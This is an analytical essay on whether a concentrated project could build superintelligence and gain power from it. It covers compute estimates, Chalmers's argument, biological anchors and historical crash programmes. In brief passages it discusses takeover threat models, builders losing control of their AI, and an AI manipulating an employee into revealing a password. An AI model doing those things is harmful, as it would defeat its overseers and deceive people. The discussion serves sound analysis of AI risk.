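# Whether a concentrated human project could build superintelligence, and what power it would give its builders

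## The argument and its terms

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, from physics to persuasion. No such system exists, but several companies say they aim to build one. Mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1960s about what would happen if someone succeeded.

One line of argument runs as follows. A determined state, company or small group could build a superintelligence if it put enough money, computing power and talent to work on the task. Its owners would then hold so much power over everyone else that ambitious people will want to get there first. The argument turns up both in calls for a government crash programme and in calls to stop. It has five premises:

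1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. A concentrated project, meaning an effort under one leadership that gathers money, computing power and talent for this purpose, could build it at a size somebody could actually attain.
3. An AI superior to everyone else's would give great leverage, meaning power over other people, firms or states.
4. That leverage would be the builder's to use. The AI would do what its owner wanted, and nobody would take it away first.
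5. Some actor able to try will want it.

The claim that a concentrated project could build superintelligence rests only on premises 1 and 2. Strictly, it needs only premise 2, which implies premise 1 because nobody can build an impossible thing. Listing them separately is still useful, because a reader may accept that superintelligence is possible and still think the missing ideas will come from decades of scattered research that no budget can speed up. The claim that success would make the builder powerful needs premises 3 and 4. It may not need superintelligence, since a company with the only AI able to do ordinary office and laboratory work could gain a lot of leverage.

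Premise 5 is about what people want, and people act on what they believe, so capable actors only need to think that the first four premises are true for a race to start. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the mere possibility of a takeover by whoever builds superintelligence first could set off an arms race between the United States and China. They also cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attempt to disarm a nuclear power. Others expect espionage to eliminate any lead. Even if the sceptics are right, fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

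Builders may have motives other than power. Ian Hogarth, an investor who has backed more than fifty AI start-ups, talked to many of the industry's leaders and reports three motives in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023): they believe that success would be hugely good for humanity, they have persuaded themselves that everyone will be better off if their own organisation is in control, and they want to be remembered. Only the second has much to do with power, and even then the builders see their control as a public service.

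*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power. The "extinction" camp expects the same rapid progress and enormous capabilities, but thinks the builders will lose control of what they have made. These two camps disagree mainly about premise 4. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance between states, which amounts to rejecting the strong form of premise 3. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across the camps. If the extinction camp is right, no builder would gain the power they sought, but a race to build superintelligence would be no less likely.

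### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Hogarth says the term usually means a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task humans can. Rendall and colleagues define it as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans. They note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Whether it has depends partly on the definition.

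The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts wisdom and skill with people among those fields as well as creative work in science. He leaves open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. Some writers reserve the word for an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. This stricter definition makes premise 3 easier to believe and premise 2 harder.

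Hogarth prefers the term "God-like AI", by which he means a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and "can transform the world around it". When a member of the web forum LessWrong reposted the essay, one reader complained that the phrase was sensationalist and gave critics an easy target. A worse problem is that using the phrase assumes most of premise 3, because if an AI that can transform the world has an owner, that owner has leverage by definition. "Superintelligence" describes only ability, so using it leaves open how much power the AI would give its owner.

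Leverage ranges from that of a firm that charges a high price for something only it can supply to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate the world against all opposition. The leverage in Premise 3 falls somewhere between the two.

A chess engine that beats every living player but can do nothing else is neither AGI nor superintelligence under these definitions. Hogarth recalls the Go champion Ke Jie, who lost to a program from the company DeepMind in 2017 and said it had become "like a god of Go". How much power such a narrow system gives its owner depends on its field. A Go program brings publicity, but software that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would be just as narrow and would let its owner do a great deal.

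It is harder to say whether a company of excellent human experts counts as superintelligent, since it can do things no individual can. Bostrom's 1998 paper rules companies out because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* allows for a collective form built out of smaller intellects, but such a collective would have to outperform every existing cognitive system, including today's companies, by a wide margin. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives an example of how organisations fall short. If someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can react only as fast as any other person, because whatever cleverness the company adds went into its procedures months or years before. Companies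 do have leverage, however, sometimes a lot of it, so power over others doesn't require superintelligence.

A million copies of one expert engineer, each running at ten times human speed, would do ten million engineer-years of work per calendar year. No copy would have a thought that the original could not have had, given enough time. In the terms of Bostrom's book, the copies would have speed and numbers but lack "quality" superintelligence, the ability to do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice.

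The benefit of working faster or adding workers depends on the task. The reading group's summary gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. One person working ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one. Copies of one engineer would also share the same blind spots, whereas a good company benefits from people who know different things. One commenter on the summary claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, as the number of scientists grew. He had not published his count, and another commenter replied that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. Still, a million copies are probably much less than a million times as useful as one.

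Whether they amount to superintelligence is a matter of judgement. They do if the engineer can learn other trades (working at ten times the speed would leave time for this) and if most fields would benefit from that much extra labour. The label hardly matters for premise 3, because rivals would face the same ten million engineer-years either way.

### Training, running and compute

The million copies may sound like a philosopher's toy. They follow fairly directly from how engineers make and use AI models.

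A current AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and a program that multiplies and adds them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the search for good values for those numbers. A language model guesses what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of words. Later stages of training reward the model for finishing tasks, but they still work by many small corrections. Running a model means using it with the parameters fixed. Training is expensive but happens once per model, after which the owner can run as many copies as the available chips will support.

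Both activities use compute, the field's word for computing power. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. "FLOPS" with a capital S, the unit Hogarth explains, measures speed in operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at full speed for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

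A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the cost of running at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens:

- Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- If the job lasts 100 days, the chips are doing about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
- Running the finished model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the same chips could then produce about 3.5 million tokens per second.
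- That is enough for some 350,000 copies, each writing ten tokens a second, which is faster than people type.

The real number would be lower, since chips that run a model spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Even so, anyone who can afford to train a large model can afford to run many copies of it. The hypothetical model might not be any good, though, and 350,000 copies of a mediocre engineer would bring problems as well as benefits.

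Hopes for better models have rested largely on scaling, which means raising performance with more compute and data. Hogarth wrote in 2023 that the compute used to train AI models had grown 100-million-fold in ten years, or a little over sixfold each year. Scaling makes premise 2 tempting because, if money can buy compute and more compute makes models more capable, a big enough budget might be enough to build superintelligence.

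### Where the argument came from

The British statistician Irving John Good had that thought when computers were still feeble. In a piece for the collection *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He guessed that they could probably reach the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He gave no evidence for these cost estimates.

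Three years later Good put the idea in the form that people still quote. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, meaning rapidly escalating progress driven by AI systems that improve their successors. The first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (as quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*). That condition makes up most of premise 4, but quotations tend to omit it. For example, a collection of Good's quotations on organism.earth ends the sentence just before it.

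In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. His guess that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better. He also held that human survival depended on building the machine early.

Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains in Kyoto, added rivalry between nations to the argument. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis 1990), written in 1989, he predicted that the main political question of the next century would be whether humans or "artilects" (artificial intellects) should be the dominant species. He doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, because he expected military powers to argue that they had to continue in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers. His later paper *The Artilect War* describes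 rival national brain-building projects modelled on space agencies, with the American and Chinese defence ministries each afraid of falling behind. The scenario ends with billions dead in a war over whether to build "godlike" machines.

De Garis bases his forecast on a count of bit flips. He puts the brain at 10¹⁶ per second and a future handheld machine at 10⁴⁰, and infers that the machine would have abilities a trillion trillion times the human level. But he also says that the supercomputers of his day came close to the brain's rate and were far from intelligent. He thinks it naive to expect a machine that could redesign itself to stay obedient, so the generals he describes are competing for something that, on his account, none of them could control. He accepts premise 5 but rejects premise 4.

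Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the subject much of its present vocabulary and brought it to a wider audience. Hogarth read the book and posted his notes for friends. In a 2023 essay, he objected that a few private companies were making decisions for everyone on Earth without democratic oversight.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, shared the worry about private control but drew a different conclusion. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the United States government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects superintelligence by 2030. The plan doesn't require outright nationalisation.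 He thinks a joint venture is more likely, in which the companies would have roughly the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

His main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that officials will not leave the technology to start-ups once they grasp what it is. But he also thinks the government ought to step in, and most of his reasons concern premise 4. One is theft. A trained model is a file, and he doubts that a private company could keep it from Chinese intelligence without help from American agencies and physical protection for its data centres. Another is safety, since competing companies may rush through an intelligence explosion when they ought to use some of their lead to take precautions. A government could also form an alliance of democracies and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

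His remaining reason is the chain of command. He writes that a company that owned superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that its chief executive wouldn't need the staff to cooperate because AI would already be doing most of their work. He would rather trust the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, all of which have held for a long time.

This is the weakest part of the argument. If automation lets a chief executive do without employees, it could also let a president do without generals, and the refusal of illegal orders is one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But he concedes that almost no one has worked out how the checks and balances would operate, and that he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

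## Whether superintelligence is possible

Aschenbrenner argues about who should build superintelligence and assumes that somebody can. The best-known defence of that assumption is *The Singularity* by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), which sets out the case as numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers argues that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. His argument allows that something could prevent this, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

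The last step relies on Good's intelligence explosion, but Premise 1 doesn't, because an AI that humans improved slowly over two hundred years would still end up a superintelligence.

### Brains and evolution

Chalmers's emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain, like any other organ, is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. He adds that people will one day be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. Such a system would be human-level AI.

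Some philosophers deny that a computer could do this. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain doesn't work by following rules. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he points out that even if they were right, AI could still be possible, because it need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose, for example, thinks that the brain uses unusual quantum processes. If so, engineers could try to build a device that uses them too.

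John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. That seems right for questions about power, since a machine that designs a better missile is just as useful to its owner even if it understands nothing. Chalmers gives more weight to the possibility that a non-physical mind affects the brain in ways no machine could copy. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't rule it out.

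The premise about emulation is the weakest. Chalmers supports it by saying that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, but this leaves out how much computation is needed. According to Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 FLOP per second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A model that divides the neuron into many compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times more than the realistic one. With nearly 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain, a whole emulation would need somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10²¹ FLOP per second. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. If thought depended on the position of every atom, emulation would still be possible in principle but would need far too much computation to be practical.

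Chalmers also argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point in the 1970s by comparing AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Shulman and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that engineers can build intelligence because evolution produced it. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, humans can't tell which case they are in just from the fact that they evolved, and evolution's success is encouraging for engineers only if it wasn't a fluke.

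The damage the effect does depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A woman who knows this learns that she is in room 7. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so she should put the probability of heads at 100/101. People who add the Self-Indication Assumption also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before she sees her room number, so the two adjustments cancel and she ends up at even odds.

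Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption and starts with even odds should think intelligence is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier to be easy to evolve than hard, because that many times more observers would exist if it were easy. This rescues the evolutionary argument, but by the same reasoning, anyone who gives any initial chance to the world containing infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does. Anyone who finds that implausible has to rely on evidence from biology instead.

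The evidence from biology is fairly encouraging. Selection effects guarantee that every step needed for human intelligence happened once among our ancestors, but not that it happened again elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. So it can't be terribly hard to get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal, unless that worm already had some lucky feature that all these lineages inherited. Nervous systems themselves may have been a fluke, since they evolved only once, and the step from clever animal to human may have been another.

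The timing of evolution on Earth gives a little evidence about that last step. If observers evolve only after several very improbable steps, then on planets where they do evolve, the steps tend to fall at roughly even intervals, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the planet's habitable period. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. From that gap, Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were fewer than eight such steps, and probably at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely.

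The objection hardly matters for premise 1. Brains exist, so the laws of physics allow them, however lucky evolution was. Luck does matter for premise 2, because no budget would be enough for a project that had to repeat a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident.

### Why human level need not be a ceiling

Chalmers argues that human-level AI could lead to superintelligence through extendible methods, which are ways of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more of it. Sexual reproduction isn't one, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be one either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than a rough one that works. Programming and machine learning do seem extendible, since programmers improve nearly every program they write and researchers keep improving their learning algorithms. Chalmers expects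 human-level AI either to come from an extendible method or to help people find one.

A sceptic of this argument would have to claim that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to build minds runs out exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds both unlikely. Evolution produced humans only recently, and it would be a strange coincidence if it had just reached the limit of possible intelligence.

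Evolution did not select for the greatest possible intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence has drawbacks, such as needing more energy and a longer childhood, and that selection stops favouring it once the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. An animal that is likely to die young gains little from being a good learner. Much of selection also acted on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites that kept evolving. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the food a person can eat, but a data centre has neither limit.

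Speed is the most obvious advantage an AI could have over a human brain. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) cites an estimate that each synapse in the brain fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second on average. The circuits in a computer chip switch billions of times a second. An AI may need many more steps for each thought, so it wouldn't necessarily think a billion times faster. But if a human-level program ran at a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

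Machines can also take in more text than a person can read. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra estimates is about a hundred lifetimes of reading at human speed. Even so, it fell far short of a competent adult. A model's owner can copy whatever it learns, and Rendall and colleagues note that AIs able to copy themselves could come to far outnumber people.

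It is harder to show that a machine could have thoughts that no human could ever have. The best evidence may be our own history, though it is only suggestive. In six million years, apes evolved into humans capable of physics. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that this took at most one very improbable step, fairly modest changes to a brain can make whole new subjects understandable. Still, the million fast copies of one engineer might count as superintelligence without any new kind of thought.

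Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is one thing that a mind can have more or less of. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need this assumption, because it can refer to specific abilities such as programming or proving theorems. But superintelligence requires superiority in nearly every field, and an AI might far exceed humans at programming while being only slightly better at making peace. Chalmers thinks many abilities will rise together but leaves open how many.

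### Two counts of what nature spent

We can know that intelligence is possible and still know little about how much computation it takes to create. Cotra tried to estimate this from the amount of computation that nature used. She asked how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A transformative model isn't quite the same as a superintelligent one, but a model that fell short of her standard would hardly count as superintelligent.

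Her low anchor is one human lifetime. She puts the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Her high anchor is all the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, roughly 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10¹⁶ seconds. For a typical moment in that history she assumes 10²¹ creatures about as complex as a nematode, a very small worm, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and the total is

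10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

By her figures, the worms are so numerous that together they do about as much computing as today's seven or eight billion humans.

| | Training compute or its equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ |
| Google's PaLM language model (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest training run with a published estimate | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's medians based on brain-sized neural networks | 10³² to 10³⁷ |
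| Evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The figures for PaLM and for brain-sized networks come from the research institute Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report. The largest known training run used about 500 times as much computation as a human lifetime and about one 200-trillionth as much as evolution.

PaLM was trained with a lifetime's worth of computation but was not as capable as a 32-year-old, so that amount is not enough by itself. Cotra never expected 10²⁴ operations to be enough. Evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, perhaps giving it some built-in grasp of faces, objects and grammar, while a model starts with none of that unless somebody supplies it. Human products also tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She therefore put the median for this hypothesis about a thousand times higher, near 10²⁷. She then ruled out amounts that companies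 had already tried without success and gave less probability to those they could easily have afforded, which raised the median further, to about 10²⁸ according to Epoch AI. She thought the hypothesis unlikely and gave it a weight of 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the estimate based on evolution and 65 per cent for those based on brain-sized networks.

Neither anchor is a strict bound. A method better than the brain's could need less than 10²⁴. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog review, notes that human designers might do better than evolution's blind chance, or worse, because many biological processes are still far beyond human technology. Cotra left about a 10 per cent chance that even 10⁴¹ would be too little. If intelligence on Earth was a fluke, a project that copied evolution might have to simulate a great many planets before one produced intelligence.

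Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, which was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from their assumptions, but the lower one seems too low. With 10²⁵ neurons, at least 1 FLOP per second for each and a billionfold speed-up, the minimum is 10³⁴ FLOP per second. That makes about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over the year, close to Cotra's total. They add that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but they can't say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range wider than the whole gap between Cotra's anchors.

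The main limitation of the anchors is that they estimate how much computation a project would need without explaining how to use it. With 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers would still have to decide what creatures to simulate, in what sort of world, and how to recognise the intelligent ones. They would need to understand much more as their budget approached the low anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP, because they would have to supply whatever evolution has already put into a newborn.

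The Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* supports the method. It accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report but still finds the report useful for setting limits. Cotra's framework has held up better than her forecast, which put the median arrival of transformative AI at around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, because most of the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

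### Arguments that nobody can build it

Several writers think no amount of compute would be enough for superintelligence. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings, which depends on its context and keeps changing how it behaves without settling into a stable pattern. In their view, equations can't adequately describe such a system, and no sample of its past behaviour represents what it will do next. A computer can only run mathematical models, so they conclude that no computer will have general intelligence.

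If this argument worked, it would rule out AGI on any computer, and with it every superintelligence that engineers currently know how to attempt. But it supports only the narrower claim that predicting what a particular person will say on a given day may well be impossible. An emulation only has to do what some competent person might do, just as a weather simulation can produce a realistic storm without getting the date right. Most AI research also doesn't try to model the brain. A chess program, for example, beats grandmasters without containing a model of one. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a machine can't do science or persuade people unless it first models a human being, which is much harder to believe.

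Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer something closer to a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument that human-like AI is possible in principle, and ask whether anyone could produce it by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who has perfect examples of what people do in various situations and can use any learning method. Her program only has to choose human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They show that a method which always achieved this in a reasonable time would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe nobody can solve efficiently. They conclude that the resources needed grow explosively as the situations become more complicated.

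Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). His main objection is that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows at most that no method can learn every possible pattern of situations and responses. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be an easy one to learn. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many towns is intractable in general, but delivery companies routinely plan good routes. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

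The reply seems to succeed. Even if it failed, the theorem would rule out only a reliable, general procedure for learning to behave as humans do. It would still allow brain emulation, a method that happens to suit human data, and an AI that was very good at physics or fraud in a way that didn't resemble human thinking.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad instead disputes the assumption that AI could improve itself fast enough for long enough to cause an intelligence explosion, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Rendall and colleagues list the paper among what might be the strongest pieces against such an explosion. If Thorstad is right, a small lead might never grow into an enormous one, and the builder might gain much less power. His argument doesn't rule out superintelligence, because slow progress can still add up to a large improvement.

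El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, takes the same side on empirical grounds. He reports that in sixty years nobody has observed sustained self-improvement by a machine, and that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. But Good predicted an intelligence explosion once machines were better than people at designing machines. No such machines existed in 2025, so the absence of an explosion by then doesn't contradict his prediction. Rendall and colleagues, writing almost a year later, think AI's role in programming may already be an early stage of an explosion.

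None of these arguments comes close to refuting premise 1, but they do show that its defenders have established less than they sometimes suggest. Chalmers shows that nothing we know forbids superintelligence, and because brains exist, human-level machines are very likely possible, but neither point shows that present methods will lead there.

### What "god-like" cannot mean

No machine will be all-knowing or all-powerful, despite what Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" suggests. Some of the wilder forecasts conflict with physics. Chalmers describes one in which AI designers double their own speed every two subjective years. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He points out that this can't happen if energy is finite. The speed of light is another limit. A signal takes about 0.07 seconds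 to reach the far side of the Earth, enough time for a chip running at a billion steps per second to take about 70 million steps. Because of such delays, an AI spread across the planet would be less like one mind than like a group of colleagues who write to each other.

Chaos limits prediction because small measurement errors in a chaotic system, such as the weather, grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, an AI with instruments a thousand times more accurate could forecast about twenty days further ahead, since a thousandfold improvement offsets only about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement would add another twenty days. An AI that controls part of the system can sometimes avoid the problem by steering instead of predicting, just as a driver can stay on the road without foreseeing every gust of wind.

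No intelligence can work out facts that its evidence doesn't contain, such as the text of a letter if someone burned the only copy and told nobody what it said. A superintelligence would get much more out of the available data than people do, but it would still have to run experiments, and some of these take time however fast the experimenter thinks. In an extreme case described by Shulman and Bostrom, someone who tried to repeat evolution with physical robots, which have to operate at the speed of the world around them, might need millions of years.

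Computational complexity sets limits that more hardware barely changes. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. The imaginary machine in de Garis's forecast flips 10⁴⁰ bits per second. If it could test one key with every flip, it would need about 4 × 10²⁹ years to try them all. But nobody has proved that there is no mathematical shortcut for breaking such ciphers, and an attacker rarely has to try every key. A superintelligence could look for a bug in the software or talk an employee into revealing a password, as human hackers already do.

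## What earlier crash programmes achieved

Premise 2 is that a determined project with enough money could build superintelligence, even though nobody yet knows how. Governments have bet large sums on unfinished technology before. Of the five programmes below, the first two succeeded and have served as models ever since. The other three aimed to build thinking machines or simulate a brain, and did not reach their goals.

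| Programme | Dates | Goal | Cost at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | $2.2 billion | A successful test in July 1945 and two bombs dropped on Japan that August |
| Apollo (US) | 1960–73 | Land people on the Moon and bring them home | $19.4 billion | Six landings, the first in 1969 |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | Computers that reason and converse | Over $400 million | Fast experimental computers that few people wanted |
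| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | About $1 billion | Better computers, but no thinking machines |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013–23 | Simulate a whole human brain | About €600 million | Brain atlases and research tools, but no simulated brain |

### The bomb and the Moon

The American government did little about the atomic bomb at first. By the spring of 1940 its uranium committee had allocated only $6,000, for graphite bricks, according to Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I*. A calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, helped to change that. They estimated that 5 kilograms of uranium would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need (the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms), but they were right that an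 aeroplane could carry one. President Roosevelt gave final approval to the bomb project in December 1942, the same month that physicists in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent went to the two sites that made the nuclear fuel. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, received 4 per cent. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists a further $70 million for research and development, out of $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945.

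Nobody knew which fuel the project could make in time, so the Army built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that its plutonium would go off too early in the simple "gun" design, which fires one piece of fuel into another. The laboratory had to switch the plutonium bomb to a much harder design, which crushes a ball of plutonium with explosives. If that design had failed, the uranium bomb would still have been on course.

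The Manhattan Project also got the resources it asked for. When copper ran short, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. At its peak it employed nearly one in a thousand Americans. Roosevelt's science adviser had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) cites an even earlier estimate of $148 million, a fifteenth of the final cost. Germany also had physicists who understood fission, but it never gave them comparable resources and never came close to a bomb.

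Apollo needed less new science. NASA's *Managing America to the Moon* calls "big science" mostly a misnomer for such programmes, which are about technology and huge machines. Engineers had long been able to use Newton's laws to calculate the speed a spacecraft needs to reach the Moon, and the rocket equation to calculate how much fuel that takes. They compared three ways of making the trip and in 1962 chose to send down a small lander while a larger ship stayed in lunar orbit. A third of the money went on the Saturn V rocket. Funding peaked at 2.2 per cent of federal spending, compared with 1 per cent for the Manhattan Project.

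### Thinking machines and a simulated brain

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to overtake American computer makers. The new computers were supposed to understand speech, translate languages and draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The method was logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine deduces what follows. The researchers thought the main obstacle was speed, so they designed computers with hundreds of processors that made deductions in parallel.

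They built such computers, but ordinary commercial machines were improving so quickly that customers had little reason to buy a specialised one. Faster deduction also didn't produce a computer that could hold a conversation. *The New York Times* reported in 1992 that the government had spent more than $400 million and was willing to give the software away to anyone.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Strategic Computing in 1983, partly out of fear of the Japanese project. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic co-pilot and the Navy a system for managing battles. It planned to improve chips, computers and AI software at the same time and then fit them together. Much of the software would be expert systems, large collections of if-then rules taken from human specialists.

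DARPA's planners estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, firing 7,000 times a second. Typical systems of the day had about 2,000 rules and fired at most 100 times a second. No theory linked those figures to the ability to drive. In its first demonstration, in 1985, the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at 3 kilometres an hour. It later went faster but was still easily confused, and DARPA dropped it before the end of the decade.

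Some of the money went to neural networks, an approach that later worked. Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. Strategic Computing provided part of his funding, though the work was a side project in a programme that mainly backed rule-based systems.

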